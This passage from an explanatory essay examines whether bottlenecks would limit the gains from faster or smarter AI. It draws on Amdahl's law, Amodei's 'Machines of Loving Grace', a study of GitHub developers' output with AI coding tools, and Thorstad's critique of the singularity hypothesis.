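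The two guesses can't both describe a project with fixed stages. A 50-fold speedup would require thinking to take about 98% of the time, leaving at most 2% for computing, so faster processors would make almost no difference. The guesses are consistent only if researchers change the way they work, which Yudkowsky expects them to do by choosing smaller experiments that finish sooner. Amdahl's law can therefore underestimate what a fast mind gains, because it assumes that the mind does the same things in the same proportions.

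A fast mind can also work on other things while it waits for data. Deutsch gives Sana the example of an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite. Faster hardware won't shorten the three years, but an artificial astronomer could run a hundred other projects in the meantime, so the wait delays each discovery without limiting how many the astronomer makes.

### What else has to speed up

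Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes such limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what AI could achieve if things go well. Economists say that an air force gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence the same way, by asking what else becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful.

He names five limits, according to *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator of his argument. Experiments take time, and some questions need data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too complex to predict. People may refuse to cooperate, or the law may require their involvement. Finally, no one can break the laws of physics. These limits affect some fields much more than others. Most of them apply to developing a new medicine, for example, but few apply to proving a theorem.

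None of this amounts to a ceiling on ability. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that AI will "continue to get smarter quickly" but that other factors will eventually limit its effect. One commenter asks how he can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks, when machines might put more thought into a problem than our whole civilisation has. The question is reasonable for laws and slow experiments, which clever people sometimes find ways around, but it has less force for the speed of light.

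### Writing code and releasing software

Software offers some evidence about bottlenecks, because AI already does much of the programming while people still do other parts of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on a task alone.

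The table shows the estimates for developers who had adopted every type of tool. A commit is a set of changes that a developer records together. A pull request is a request for other developers to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a version of the project packaged for people to use.

| Measure | Amount with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
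| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months hadn't increased in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks at the stages where people still review code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is

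Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If X becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26%.

The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Developers may adopt AI tools just as they get busier, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The study also provides little evidence about the quality of the software or about companies' internal programs. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated a much smaller effect even on the amount of code. It found that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that developers' code contributions had risen by only 3.6%.

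The number of releases is evidence of how much practical benefit an AI brings, not of how able it is. If a company switched to an AI that wrote far better programs, releases might hardly increase as long as people reviewed them at the same pace. If it hired more reviewers instead, releases would increase without the AI becoming more able. The human review bottleneck may also be temporary, since an AI that could reliably review code would remove part of it.

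### Whether self-improvement would slow down

The philosopher David Thorstad applies the same reasoning to Good's intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect machines' intelligence to grow quickly for long. He doesn't argue that machines far more intelligent than people are impossible.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that discoveries get harder to make. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch are soon gone. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving rapidly between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems,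 not the researchers, so it would affect artificial researchers too.

Thorstad's examples show that research gets harder, but chips kept improving because companies spent far more on research. An AI that improves itself could also add to the research effort, so the outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before, and the first takes a year. If each improvement also triples the amount of research the AI can do in a year, the tenth takes less than ten days. If it increases that amount by only half, the tenth takes about 13 years. Thorstad's examples don't show which of these cases AI research would resemble.

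Bottlenecks make it less likely that faster minds would escape the ceiling. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. For instance, if every new machine had to train for a month, no improvement could take less than a month, however quickly the machines thought.

Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are a logarithmic scale. Under the rating formula, every 400 points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The gains look linear or exponential depending on the scale, and he doesn't show that ratings are the right scale for comparing minds.

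Greater ability might shorten bottlenecks that speed alone does not. In the 100-week project, a more able scientist might find an experiment that takes two weeks instead of 20. If thinking were also 1,000 times faster, the project would finish about 48 times faster, rather than five times. If there is a ceiling on ability, fast machines would have to find such shortcuts with minds no better than ours. People have already found some. For example, doctors often judge a drug by whether it lowers blood pressure, which they can tell within weeks, instead of waiting years to count heart attacks.
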